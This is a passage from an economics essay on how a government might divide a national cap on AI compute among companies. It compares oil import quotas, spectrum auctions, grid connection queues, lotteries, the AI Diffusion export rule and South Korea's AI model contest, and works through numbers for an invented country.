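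The proposed tariff would have started at about $1.45 a barrel, to cut the domestic price from $3.30 to about $3.00. Canadian oil would eventually have entered duty-free, and the tariff on Venezuelan oil would have been 20 cents lower than on Eastern Hemisphere oil. For security reasons, a ceiling would have remained on imports from the Eastern Hemisphere, the only supplies that seemed insecure.

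In *Memorandum From C. Fred Bergsten of the National Security Council Staff*, a summary for Henry Kissinger from January 1970, Bergsten wrote that more competition would benefit consumers by perhaps $5 billion a year. That is too high for the first step alone. Americans used about 5.4 billion barrels of oil in 1970, on Cicchetti and Gillen's figures, so a 10% price cut would have saved them about $1.8 billion. The $5 billion is closer to the savings from the 25% cut that Shultz eventually hoped to reach, about $4.4 billion.

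The Secretaries of the Interior and Commerce and the chairman of the Federal Power Commission dissented. In their *Minority Report* (Office of the Historian), they argued that choosing a tariff to produce a $3.00 price would amount to price fixing. They also argued that lower prices would discourage exploration, and that a fall to $2.50 would leave the country dependent on distant suppliers within ten years. They blamed the programme's faults on uneven administration and proposed to keep the quotas and raise them gradually. Their security argument was serious, but it supported high domestic prices, which a higher tariff could also have provided, and it did not explain why refiners should receive the import rights for free.

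The White House had political reasons to avoid the decision. *Notes on a Meeting of the Cabinet Task Force* (1969), prepared for the Task Force's November 1969 meeting with Nixon and published by the Office of the Historian, warned that the public would see inaction as surrender to special interests. It also warned that the government would lose credibility if it used national security to justify an industry's privileges. Peter Flanigan, the presidential assistant handling the matter, nevertheless proposed a course that would delay the decision and perhaps avoid it. In a second memorandum, Bergsten objected to giving foreign policy as the excuse when "the real reason is domestic politics".

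Nixon published the report in February 1970 and kept the quotas. Flanigan (1970), in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for International Economic Affairs (Flanigan)*, sent him a statement for approval. It praised the Task Force, noted that its members disagreed and set up another committee.

Changes in the oil market ended the quota programme in 1973. Domestic production could no longer keep up with demand, and Nixon raised the quotas repeatedly. In January 1973 he raised the limit on imports east of the Rockies from 1.165 million to 2.025 million barrels a day in one proclamation. By then the price of foreign oil was catching up with the domestic price, so import tickets soon had little exchange value. On 1 May a system of import fees replaced the quotas. Former ticket holders could still import a certain amount without paying the fees, under an exemption due to run out by 1980.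 Companies with deals in Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands kept those deals.

### What companies spend to win a rent

Cicchetti and Gillen estimated that the quotas made West Coast consumers pay oil producers and refiners about $720 million more in 1970 than they would have paid at the world price. The loss to the country as a whole was smaller, about $224 million by their estimate. Half of this was the extra cost of pumping American oil, and the other half was the benefit people lost by using less oil. The second half is a rough guess, because they assumed that demand responds to price as strongly as supply does.

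This way of counting treats most of the $720 million as money that merely changed hands. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that such transfers have a further cost. A theft moves property from one person to another, but the burglar spends time and money on it, and householders buy locks. Rent-seeking by companies, and their rivals' efforts to stop it, are costs of the same kind. Anne Krueger coined the term "rent-seeking" in 1974, in an article on import licences in India and Turkey. She pointed out that when officials allot licences by factory capacity, firms have a reason to build factories they don't need. The trucks at Brownsville were a small example of such waste, as they carried oil across a border and back only to change its legal status.

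A simple model shows how large the waste could become. Suppose *n* equal rivals compete for a rent *R*, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent. A rival that spends *x* while the others together spend *S* has an expected gain of

*R* × *x*/(*x* + *S*) − *x*

It keeps spending until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar, which happens when *R* × *S*/(*x* + *S*)² = 1. Equal rivals spend the same amount, so *S* is (*n* − 1)*x*. Solving for *x* gives

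spending by each rival = *R* × (*n* − 1)/*n*²

total spending = *R* × (*n* − 1)/*n*

Two rivals together spend half the rent competing for it, and four spend three-quarters. At the $3,000 per permit assumed earlier, 51 million permits would carry a rent of $153 billion a year. If four labs competed for them, each would spend about $29 billion a year, for a total of about $115 billion.

Real spending may be far lower, because the model makes a firm's chances proportional to its spending, and the tenth lobbyist surely achieves less than the first. A common variant raises each firm's spending to a power *r* before comparing it with the others', which makes total spending *r*(*n* − 1)/*n* of the rent. If *r* is 0.1, a firm that spends twice as much as an equal rival improves its odds by only about 7%, and the four labs spend about $11.5 billion.

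In the model, companies also compete for the whole rent every year. Under the oil programme, however, the sliding scale settled a large part of the division, and companies fought mainly over changes and exceptions to the scale. A rule that helps a whole class of firms also gives each of them a reason to let the others pay for the lobbying. Tullock remarked on how little companies seemed to spend on politics compared with the favours at stake. But companies can also pay for favours with investments, as Phillips did in Puerto Rico, and lobbying budgets leave out that cost.

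### Tickets and compute permits compared

A compute allowance would share many of the features that made oil import tickets worth fighting over. Its main recipients would be few and well organised, since a handful of companies own most AI compute. The rent would probably be larger than it was for oil. At a dollar a barrel, the rent on all imports allowed under the 1970 ceiling east of the Rockies would have been about $450 million a year in 1970 dollars, compared with $30 billion in the invented country. A security rationale would be just as easy to stretch. A lab could ask for extra permits to defend computer networks, a cloud company to keep allied governments as customers, and a chip designer to preserve an essential industry.

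A government might most want to copy the programme's small-refiner scale. Suppose the invented country gave every holder permits for all of its first million H100-equivalents and divided the rest of the allowance in proportion to what each held above that. Universities, government and newcomers would keep all their machines. Compared with plain grandfathering, Lab C's permits would rise from 1.43 million to 1.56 million, while Lab A's would fall from 4.29 million to 3.78 million, costing Lab A about $1.5 billion a year. But Lab A could recover more than $600 million of that by splitting into two equal companies, each with its own first million. The government would need a rule that counts firms under common control as one. That rule could lead to years of legal disputes in AI, where cloud companies own large stakes in labs that rent from them.

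Exceptions would be harder to grant under a treaty. Nixon could relieve pressure for more tickets by raising the ceiling, but a government with a fixed national allowance could not. Officials would still be tempted to change what counts towards the limit. In 1967 the US government redefined a category of heavy fuel oil so that a lighter grade could enter without a quota. A government could do much the same for a favoured company by deciding that some of its chips are not AI chips, although other parties to the treaty would have reason to object.

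The largest difference is in how to value a permit. Analysts could subtract the foreign price of oil from the domestic price to value an import ticket and estimate the cost to consumers. If the treaty capped every major country, there would be no large uncapped market for comparison. A government could compare the rental price of a chip with the cost of owning and running it, but companies keep many of those costs secret, and a high rental price may partly reflect a temporary shortage of chips. An auction would reveal the price of a permit directly. If permits were free and companies could not trade them, their value might never become public.

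That would make an unfair division harder to challenge. Bohi and Russell observe that most consumers failed to notice that their oil was not getting cheaper, even though they could compare its price with the foreign price. The quotas ended because import tickets lost their value when foreign oil became expensive. Compute permits would instead tend to gain value as demand for AI grew under a fixed cap, so their holders would have more to defend each year.

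## Selling shares by auction, and the record of spectrum sales

If the US government had auctioned its oil import tickets, it would have collected the scarcity rent itself, and everyone would have known what a ticket was worth. Since the 1990s, many governments have auctioned licences for radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that carries broadcasts and phone calls. Transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other, so governments have to limit who may transmit, much as they would have to limit who may run AI chips under a cap.

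### From hearings to sales

Congress created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1934 to license private users of spectrum. For decades the agency chose between rival applicants at hearings, where lawyers argued over whose service would be better for the public. The winner paid nothing for the licence, though a broadcaster could later sell its station for far more than the equipment was worth.

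In *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), the economist Ronald Coase argued against having officials choose who gets radio frequencies. Defenders of the system said officials had to choose because frequencies are scarce. Coase replied that land, labour and capital are scarce too, and that prices usually determine who gets them. He blamed interference on unclear rights. If the law defined what each licence holder could do, holders could trade those rights, and frequencies would tend to go to whoever could make the most of them. A commissioner asked whether it was all a big joke when Coase presented this idea to the FCC.

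Coase's point about trade also applies to permits given away free, so it does not by itself justify an auction. Two further reasons to sell are that a good initial division avoids the time and bargaining that trading takes, and that the public gets the money.

Congress authorised spectrum auctions in 1993, after lotteries whose winners often resold their licences for a windfall, according to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Federal Communications Commission's Spectrum Auction Authority* (2026). The law requires the FCC to pursue competition and efficient use as well as some return for the public, and forbids it to justify a decision mainly by expected revenue. The first sale, in July 1994, raised $617 million from ten national paging licences, and a sale in 2021 raised about $81 billion. Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, quotes an auction consultant's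 estimate that spectrum sales have raised hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide since 1994.

### How the auctions work

A phone company's bid for a licence in Chicago depends on whether it can also get one in Milwaukee. If the government sold licences one at a time, the company would have to bid on the first without knowing the price of the second. The economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee proposed the simultaneous multiple-round auction to address this problem.

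Before the auction, each bidder pays a deposit, which sets how much spectrum it may bid for. All licences are open at the same time. In each round, bidders can raise the price of any licence, and the auctioneer publishes the highest bids and sets a slightly higher minimum for the next round. A bidder that makes too few bids loses part of its right to bid later, so nobody can wait until the end to start bidding. The auction closes for every licence at once, when a round passes with no new bid on any of them. Bidders can therefore switch to a similar licence when one gets expensive. But a company that needs two licences together may win only one, at a price that was worth paying only if it won both.

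A clock auction is simpler and works well when the units are identical. The auctioneer announces a price per unit, and each bidder states how many units it wants at that price. If the total exceeds the supply, the auctioneer raises the price and asks again. Bidders may keep or reduce their quantities as the price rises but not increase them. The auction ends when demand no longer exceeds supply, and every winner pays the same price per unit.

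The FCC used a clock auction for Auction 110, which offered ten equal blocks of spectrum in each area. According to TelecomLead's *FCC*, a trade news report, the winners then bid for specific frequencies in a second phase. Compute permits would not need a second phase, because H100-equivalents are by definition interchangeable.

A combinatorial auction, a more elaborate format in which bidders make offers for packages, might suit permits for computing done at particular times. A package could be an uninterrupted month, or a choice between fewer new chips and more hours on old ones. Salmon reported in September 2025 that Milgrom's firm Auctionomics and the exchange company OneChronos planned a market of this kind for ordinary computing time. Most buyers then still had to call a cloud company for a quote.

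### An auction in the invented country

Suppose the invented country reserves 1.5 million of its 10 million permits for government, universities and other protected users, and sells the remaining 8.5 million for one year by clock auction. Lab A wants 5 million permits and would pay up to $20,000 for each. Lab B wants 4 million at up to $18,000, Lab C 3 million at up to $12,000, and newcomers 2 million at up to $9,000. These sums are what a permit is worth to each bidder after it has paid for its machines. They are much higher than the $3,000 assumed earlier.

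| Price per permit | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Newcomers | Total demand (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| $10,000 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| $15,000 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| $18,000 | 5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 8.5 |

At $18,000 Lab B no longer gains from an extra permit, so it accepts 3.5 million and the bidding ends. The government sells 8.5 million permits at that price and receives $153 billion. The permits are worth $163 billion a year to the winners, and Lab A keeps the $10 billion difference. If the government had instead given the permits away in proportion to the four groups' past holdings and banned trading, they would have been worth only about $147 billion to their holders. But Lab C and the newcomers win no permits in the auction.

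The result also depends on Lab B bidding honestly, and Lab B would do better not to. If it asks for only 3.5 million permits from the start, demand falls to 8.5 million when Lab C drops out at just above $12,000. Lab B gets as many permits as before and saves $21 billion. Lab A saves $30 billion, and the government's revenue falls by a third, to $102 billion. Economists call this demand reduction, and it is a danger in any uniform-price auction with a few large bidders.

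In 1961 the economist William Vickrey described a pricing rule that removes the temptation. Each winner pays the value that other bidders lose because it took part. Without Lab A, the other bidders would have used the permits to produce $121.5 billion of value. With Lab A in the auction they produce $63 billion, so Lab A pays $58.5 billion. By the same calculation Lab B pays $40.5 billion. Neither lab can lower its bill by understating what it wants. But the total is only $99 billion, and Lab A pays slightly more per permit than Lab B, which a government would probably find harder to explain than a single price.

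### Sales with too few bidders

Companies have reduced their demand in real auctions. When Germany sold ten blocks of mobile phone spectrum in 1999, the only serious bidders were Mannesmann and T-Mobil. Mannesmann opened at 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on the other five. The minimum raise was 10%, which would bring the lower bid to about 20 million. T-Mobil took this as an offer to split the blocks equally at that price, and the auction ended after two rounds. Paul Klemperer, who helped design Britain's 2000 auction, describes this case in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (2002).

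That British auction sold five licences for third-generation (3G) mobile networks and raised £22.5 billion, about €650 per resident. Thirteen companies bid, partly because the government had reserved one licence for a newcomer, which the four existing operators could not buy. Switzerland sold four 3G licences a few months later and raised about €20 per resident. It had allowed companies to bid jointly, and the number of bidders fell from nine to four shortly before the start, so each got a licence at close to the minimum price. In the Netherlands, five established operators competed for five licences. Most strong newcomers saw little chance of winning and joined an established operator, and the sale raised about €170 per resident.

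Part of the gap reflects falling telecom share prices during 2000, but Klemperer attributes it mostly to the number of bidders. This is a bad sign for a compute auction, in which a handful of labs would account for most of the demand. A government could ban joint bids and set a high minimum price. In the invented country, a minimum of $16,000 would reduce the value of Lab B's trick from $21 billion to $7 billion. But the government would have to guess the right minimum. At $19,000, Lab B would buy nothing and 3.5 million permits would go unsold.

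### Credit and discounts

The FCC's best-known failure came from trying to help small companies. In 1996 it auctioned 493 mobile phone licences, known as the C block, that large companies could not buy. Winners paid 10% of the price upfront and the rest over ten years at a low interest rate. They bid about $10 billion, more than twice as much per resident as large phone companies had paid for similar licences a year earlier.

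Credit of this kind rewards overbidding. Imagine a licence that will turn out to be worth either $150 million or $50 million, with equal chances. It is worth $100 million on average, and a bidder paying cash should stop there. A bidder that pays 10% down can keep the licence if it proves valuable and go bankrupt if it doesn't. If its bid is *b* million dollars, its expected gain is

½(150 − *b*) − ½(0.1*b*)

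which stays positive until *b* reaches about 136. The buyer with the least to lose can therefore outbid a sound company that would use the licence better.

Licence values fell soon after the sale, and several large winners went bankrupt. NextWave, which had bid $4.7 billion, went bankrupt in 1998. The FCC cancelled its licences and resold them in 2001 for roughly $16 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that bankruptcy law did not allow the cancellation. Much of the spectrum lay idle during these years. If a bankrupt AI company kept its permits in the same way, part of the national allowance would go unused.

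The FCC stopped lending to bidders but still gave small businesses discounts. In an auction that ended in January 2015, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless claimed a 25% discount, worth $3.3 billion. The satellite television company DISH owned 85% of each. The FCC decided that DISH controlled them and refused the discount, and the two companies defaulted on some of the licences they had won.

Those licences made up most of what the FCC sold in June 2026, more than eleven years later. FCC rules require a defaulter to pay the difference if the next buyer pays less. DISH's owner, EchoStar, owed nothing more because the new bids passed $2.9 billion, according to Inside Towers' *AWS-3 Auction Concludes with All 200 Licenses Sold*. The FCC's revenue was protected, but the public had gone without the use of the spectrum in the meantime.

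Discounts would be just as tempting to large AI labs. In the invented country, a 25% discount would let newcomers raise their highest bid from $9,000 to $12,000, which is still too low to win. They would need a 50% discount to match Lab B, and a lab with a stake in a qualifying newcomer could then save $9,000 on every permit it bought through that newcomer.

### The return of American auctions

The FCC's general authority to hold auctions lapsed in March 2023 because members of Congress wanted to extend it but disagreed about other parts of the bills. The agency concluded that it could not hand over some licences it had already sold, and Congress had to pass a special law to release them. Companies could still buy spectrum from each other during the lapse, and Verizon agreed to buy licences from UScellular for $1 billion. A newcomer to a compute market would similarly have to buy from its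 competitors if the government's sales stopped.

A budget law of July 2025 restored the authority to auction spectrum until September 2034. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires the sale of 800 megahertz but excludes two bands, including one that the military uses. The Service also reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects the sales to raise over $85 billion.

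A separate law from December 2024 authorised the June 2026 sale, Auction 113. The FCC sold all 200 licences for $3.57 billion after 72 rounds, and seven of the 17 qualified bidders won at least one, according to the FCC's *Public Reporting System*. Small-business and rural discounts totalled only $541,250. Verizon bought 82 licences for $3.16 billion, 89% of the total, based on figures in Telecompetitor's *FCC announces winners of its recent spectrum auction*. T-Mobile paid $278 million for 102. The three national carriers, Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T, won 194 of the 200 licences.

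Congress had committed most of the money before anyone bid. It let the FCC borrow $3.08 billion against the proceeds to pay network operators for replacing Chinese equipment, and the agency had distributed the borrowed money by February. A government that relied on revenue from compute permits would also have a stake in how much they sold for. It might resist reserving permits for universities, or press for a higher cap in treaty negotiations if it expected selling more permits to raise more money.

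### When the highest bid is not the best use

Christoph argues that tradable permits direct scarce frontier compute to its highest-value uses. This is true if what a company is willing to pay matches what its computing is worth to the country. A lab that offers $20,000 for a permit because its customers value the service that much should probably get it ahead of one that offers $12,000.

Bids do not reflect harm to other people. Suppose each chip that Lab A runs exposes the public to an expected loss of $10,000 a year, because its models have a small chance of causing a disaster. Lab A's use of a permit is then worth $10,000 to the country, which is less than Lab C's $12,000. The best division would give Lab B 4 million permits, Lab C 3 million and Lab A only 1.5 million, but Lab A would still win 5 million in the auction. Officials could add $10,000 to Lab A's price, but nobody has a reliable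 way to estimate that figure. Bids also leave out benefits that a company cannot sell, such as published research on controlling AI. A dominant lab may also pay extra to keep permits away from rivals, which is a reason to limit how many permits each lab can hold.

Access to money also affects who can win an auction. Suppose two companies could each earn $18,000 a year from a permit, after other costs, and the government sells five-year permits for a single payment. A large lab that borrows at 5% can pay about $77,900, while a newcomer that has to pay investors 20% can offer only about $53,800. Some of the newcomer's higher cost of capital reflects a real risk that it will fail, but some may reflect only that investors know it less well. Resale doesn't solve this problem, because the newcomer would still have to raise the money to buy a permit from the large lab.

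### How long permits last and when buyers pay

If companies pay for each year just before it starts, a newcomer does not have to raise five years' money at once. Unlike the C-block borrowers, a company would never hold a permit it had not paid for. The law would need to state that permits end when payment stops, even in bankruptcy, to avoid repeating the NextWave dispute.

One-year permits would also let the government follow changes in the cap and give newcomers a chance to bid every year. But an AI chip is useful for several years and a data centre building for much longer, and few companies would spend billions on machines that they might have to switch off after a year. A reasonable compromise is to sell five-year permits for a fifth of the allowance each year. In the invented country that would be 1.7 million permits a year, after a first sale of permits with staggered end dates. Long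 or permanent permits give companies more certainty, but the public loses any rise in value that bidders failed to foresee, and bidders could misjudge it badly when the world's stock of compute is tripling in a year.

*Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (FCC, 2026) sets out the agency's current payment terms, which are strict. Bidders in Auction 113 paid deposits about eight weeks before the bidding. Winners had to bring their total payment up to 20% of the price by 13 July, less than three weeks after the sale, and pay the rest by 27 July. The FCC grants a licence only after full payment. A winner that defaults owes any amount by which the winning bid at the next sale falls short of its own, plus 20% of the lower of the two bids.

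Default would be expensive in the invented country under these rules. If Lab B failed to pay for its 3.5 million permits and the government resold them at $15,000 each, Lab B would owe a $3,000 shortfall and a $3,000 penalty on every permit, or $21 billion in total. That would deter careless bids only from companies able to pay it, so large deposits would still be necessary.

### Plan A's permits and dividend

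In Plan A, the AI Futures Project scenario, the government auctions permits to build compute and robots and uses the revenue to fund a "Citizen's Dividend" paid to every citizen. Companies can trade the permits freely. The dividend is important in the scenario because only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, analyse the plan as a tax on compute and robots that pays for a basic income. They expect machines to earn almost all income once AI can do every essential job. In their model the inequality of incomes, measured as the variance of each person's income relative to the average, is then proportional to

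(1 − *τ*)²

where *τ* is the share of machine income that the government collects and pays out equally. If the permits capture half of that income, the variance falls to a quarter of what it would have been.

Growiec and colleagues think the sale has a practical advantage over an ordinary tax, because companies pay before they build and have less opportunity to hide profits or move them abroad. But the machines still belong to a few owners. Growiec and colleagues prefer to give everyone a share of the capital itself, partly because they expect owners facing a tax to lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than profits. Their comparison with a tax also leaves out another advantage of the auction. A tax on chips normally discourages people from building them, but a binding cap already fixes the number of chips, so the government can charge for permits, up to the scarcity rent, without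 reducing the amount of compute.

The size of the dividend is much less certain. The scenario puts it at $45,000 in 2032, when the American cap is 80 million robots as well as the 5 billion H100-equivalents. If the government sold permits for all those robots in one year at the scenario's price of $200,000 each, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $46,000 for each of some 345 million Americans. Compute permits therefore seem to add little, unless many of the robots got their permits in earlier years. For later years, the notes to an episode of the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity* with two of the scenario's writers as guests mention a dividend of $1 million a year, rising to $10 million by 2040.

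One reviewer who largely endorses Plan A thinks $200,000 is too low for a robot permit, given how fast the scenario's economy grows. *Cap and trade question AI 2040*, a forum post, objects that expensive permits would drive some developers into secret labs. A commenter replied that a high price makes evasion more tempting, but that some developers would do less instead of hiding. The post offers no evidence on how many would hide, and inspection would matter at least as much as the price.

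Any forecast of permit prices is unreliable because the price is the difference between two larger numbers, a chip's earnings and its cost. In the earlier example, a chip earned $13,000 a year and cost $10,000, which left a rent of $3,000. A 10% change in the chip's earnings would change the rent by 43% in the same direction. A dividend that depended on permit sales would vary just as sharply, and households without wages would need the government to save in good years or make up the shortfall in bad ones.

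## Queues, lotteries and selection by officials

Auctions favour companies that can raise a lot of money. A government that dislikes this can give permits to whoever applies first, draw names at random, or let officials choose. The permits carry a scarcity rent under all three methods, so applicants will still make some effort to get them.

### First come, first served

A queue requires only a record of when each applicant applied, so officials don't have to judge the applicants. In the invented country, Lab A held 6 million H100-equivalents before the cap and Lab B held 4 million. If both apply for that many permits in the first minute, they take the whole allowance of 10 million, and everyone else has to wait until one of them gives some up.

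It also makes sense for developers to apply for permits they will probably never use. Suppose an application for 10,000 permits costs $100,000 to prepare, and each permit is worth $3,000 a year in rent, or $30 million a year in total. A developer with only a 1% chance of getting its data centre built should still apply, because its expected rent from one year alone is $300,000.

The queue to connect power stations to the US electricity grid filled up in much this way. A developer applies to the grid operator, which studies what new lines and equipment the project would require. Under the old federal rules, operators studied requests one at a time in order of arrival. If early applicants used up the spare capacity on existing lines, later applicants might have to pay for new lines. Developers therefore applied early and filed many requests. When a developer withdrew a request, the operator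 might have to redo its studies for the projects behind it in the queue.

By the end of 2022, projects with a total capacity of over 2,000 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the US grid, according to K&L Gates' *Order No 2023 Interconnection Reform is Finally Here* (2023). That is well above the capacity of all the country's operating power stations. Most of these projects will probably never be built, since researchers at Berkeley Lab found that about 80% of projects withdraw, according to PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues*.

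In July 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) replaced "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served". Developers must now show that they control a site, commit more money and pay larger penalties if they withdraw. Operators study projects in groups and must meet firm deadlines. FERC expected group studies to reduce delays and divide the cost of upgrades better, according to Hunton's *FERC'S Order No. 2023*.

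A penalty changes the calculation for the speculative developer. If it forfeits $3 million when it fails to build, applying is worthwhile only when

30*p* > 0.1 + 3(1 − *p*)

where *p* is its chance of building and the sums are in millions of dollars. The minimum chance rises from about 0.3% to 9.4%. But the deposit also has to come from somewhere. Tying up $3 million costs $150,000 a year for a large lab that borrows at 5%, and $600,000 for a newcomer whose investors want 20%. Queues with serious deposits therefore bring back some of the advantage that money gives in an auction.

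The grid queue has shrunk since the reform, from a peak of nearly 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 2,061 at the end of 2025, according to the American Public Power Association, which notes that the process remains slow. Wilson (2026) reports in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW* that the seven regional grid operators dropped 460 gigawatts from their queues between 2023 and 2026. Wilson credits reforms by the operators in California, New York and the mid-Atlantic region, though cuts to federal tax credits for wind and solar probably drove out some projects too. New applications can quickly refill a queue. When PJM, the mid-Atlantic operator, added its first group of projects under the new system, the national total rose back above 2,000 gigawatts for a while, according to Interconnection.fyi, which tracks the queues.

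FERC's 2023 reform covers only power stations, but data centres now have to wait for connections too. In October 2025 the US Energy Secretary asked FERC to write rules for connecting very large users to the transmission network. Under the proposal, data centres that agreed to cut their consumption when the grid was short of power would have their connection requests studied faster. A compute agency could similarly move applicants up the queue if they agreed to switch off their chips on request.

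Under a fixed cap, a queue for compute permits would move only when a holder gave up permits, and holders would have little reason to do that while the permits were valuable. The queue for grid connections does not have this problem because grid operators can build more lines, so a patient developer can expect to be connected eventually.

### The country caps in the AI Diffusion rule

The closest any government has come to a national compute allowance was an American limit on chip exports, which would also have worked as a queue. The Biden administration issued this limit, the AI Diffusion rule, in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule exempted close allies from most limits and kept a near-ban on sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) capped most other countries at 790 million units of processing performance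 for 2025 to 2027. That is about 50,000 advanced chips, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and countries that signed a security agreement could have twice as many.

The rule had no method for ranking buyers within a country. Under the licensing policy, reproduced in eCFR's *Regional stability*, officials would presume approval for every application until the licensed chips reached the cap, and refuse applications after that. Price, need and the purpose of the computing did not affect the order. Applying earlier might not have helped either, because chips counted toward the cap only once the Bureau had licensed them. If a company's application took longer to review, one that applied later could have received the remaining chips.

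To test readiness, the Bureau required applicants to attach a purchase order or a firm contract for the chips, and licences would normally last one year. But the contract could be conditional on getting the licence, so a speculative buyer would have risked very little. The Bureau also planned to publish a running total for each country, as described in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. This would have helped buyers plan, but they could also have used it to see when to rush their applications.

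The largest buyers could have avoided the queue. A data centre company that passed a security review would have received its own allocation in each country, separate from the country's cap. By 2027 this allocation would have reached 5,064 million units, or about 320,000 H100s. One approved company could therefore have installed more than six times as many chips in a country as all the licensed buyers under the cap combined. In practice, officials would have allocated most of the compute by choosing which companies to approve, and only the rest through the queue.

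Nobody found out how well this would work, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. A year later GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. The Bureau formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

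### Drawing lots

Applying first gives no advantage in a lottery, and officials cannot favour anyone if the draw is not rigged. The FCC began awarding mobile phone licences by lottery in the 1980s because its hearings were too slow for the number of applicants.

The switch to lotteries brought in far more applications. The FCC received nearly 400,000 for cellular licences, many from people who had no intention of running a phone network and had paid a specialist firm to prepare the paperwork. One group won the licence for Cape Cod in 1989 and soon sold it to the phone company Southwestern Bell for about $41 million. The lotteries also saved less time than the FCC had hoped. It was still awarding rural licences at the end of the decade, and phone companies then had to buy licences from scattered winners to put together regional networks.

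Suppose the invented country divides its 10 million permits into 100 lots of 100,000 and allocates them by lottery. If existing users get one entry for every 100,000 machines they already have, there are 140 entries, each with a 10 in 14 chance of winning. On average, everyone gets the same share as under grandfathering. But the universities have only four entries, so they have about a one in three chance of losing at least half their machines. Lab A has 60 entries, so its result will be close to the average.

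If anyone may enter and outsiders submit another 1,260 entries, the existing users can expect to win only 10 of the 100 lots. They then have to buy or rent the other 9 million permits from people who own no chips, at a cost of $27 billion a year. A lot is worth $300 million a year, so if an entry costs $10,000 to prepare, outsiders have reason to keep entering until there are about 3 million entries. Applicants would then have spent $30 billion preparing them, which equals the entire rent for a year.

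The government could charge $10,000 for each entry and keep the paperwork simple. The applicants' money would go to the public instead of being wasted, though the government would in effect be selling permits by lottery. The government could also ban resale, which would keep speculators out but leave permits with winners who turned out not to need them. Limiting entry to organisations with a data centre ready to run would work better, but officials would have to decide who qualifies.

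### South Korea's contest for chips

In South Korea, officials have openly chosen which teams get to use advanced chips at public expense, through a contest. The government launched it in June 2025 to develop a Korean AI model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The government eliminates some teams in each round. South Korea has no national cap on compute, so losing teams can still buy chips on the market.

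The government began with five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. In January 2026 it eliminated NC AI and Naver Cloud, which it thought had relied too heavily on parts of a Chinese model. It then admitted another start-up, Motif Technologies, through an additional call for entrants (정, 2026, *독파모 2차도 이변 없었다···LG·SKT·업스테이지 생존*).

The second round ended on 18 August 2026 with Motif's elimination. The science ministry gave up to 40 points for benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities), 35 for expert opinion and 25 for user opinion. The scores were close, according to *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획* (안, 2026).

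| Part of the evaluation | Maximum points | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

Motif objected and asked the ministry to disclose the detailed scores and criteria. Motif's model had scored 47 on a widely used independent index, compared with 37 for Upstage's, 35 for SK Telecom's and 31 for LG's (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry defended its weighting and promised a decision within 15 days.

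With scores this close, the weights could easily have decided the result. Under the ministry's weights, a team that came first on benchmarks but last with both experts and users would lose by 3.4 points to a rival with the opposite results. If benchmarks had counted for 60 points and the other two parts for 20 each, the same team would have won by about 0.6. Neither set of weights is obviously wrong. Experts and users may notice faults that benchmarks miss, and companies can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. But a losing team that cannot see the detailed scores cannot tell whether the result reflects a reasonable judgement or favouritism.

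The government also began to reconsider the prize while the contest was still running. In September it was reviewing whether to hold the final round, though the science minister said the project would continue. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that by October the ministry planned to choose two finalists in February 2027 and start a separate programme for frontier models a month later. The ministry had not made clear how the two programmes would divide the work. Teams that had planned around the first contest could not know how much winning it would be worth.

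### A negotiated split in the United Arab Emirates

Officials can also divide chips by negotiation, without a contest. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth of the chips would go to G42, an Emirati technology company with close ties to the ruling family, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. The yearly quota was about ten times what the AI Diffusion rule would have allowed an ordinary country over three years.

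Two governments can agree on such a split quickly and with very little information about the possible users. But the reported terms include no reason for giving G42 a fifth of the chips rather than a tenth or a half, and no share for other Emirati companies. A smaller company in the Emirates would presumably have to rent compute from G42 or an American cloud provider.

### Speed, information and newcomers

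Queues and lotteries slow down badly when it is cheap to apply, though both look faster than a contest. South Korea's contest will have taken about 20 months by the time the government names its finalists. That is a long time in such a fast-growing industry, although the teams could use their chips in the meantime.

A pure queue or lottery requires almost no information about applicants. Once a government adds a test of readiness to keep out speculators, officials have to check sites, contracts and finances, and can favour a company by accepting weak evidence from it. They have much more discretion in a contest, where they both choose the criteria and judge the results. Published scores and a right of appeal limit this discretion, but companies that depend on officials for their next allocation may be reluctant to complain.

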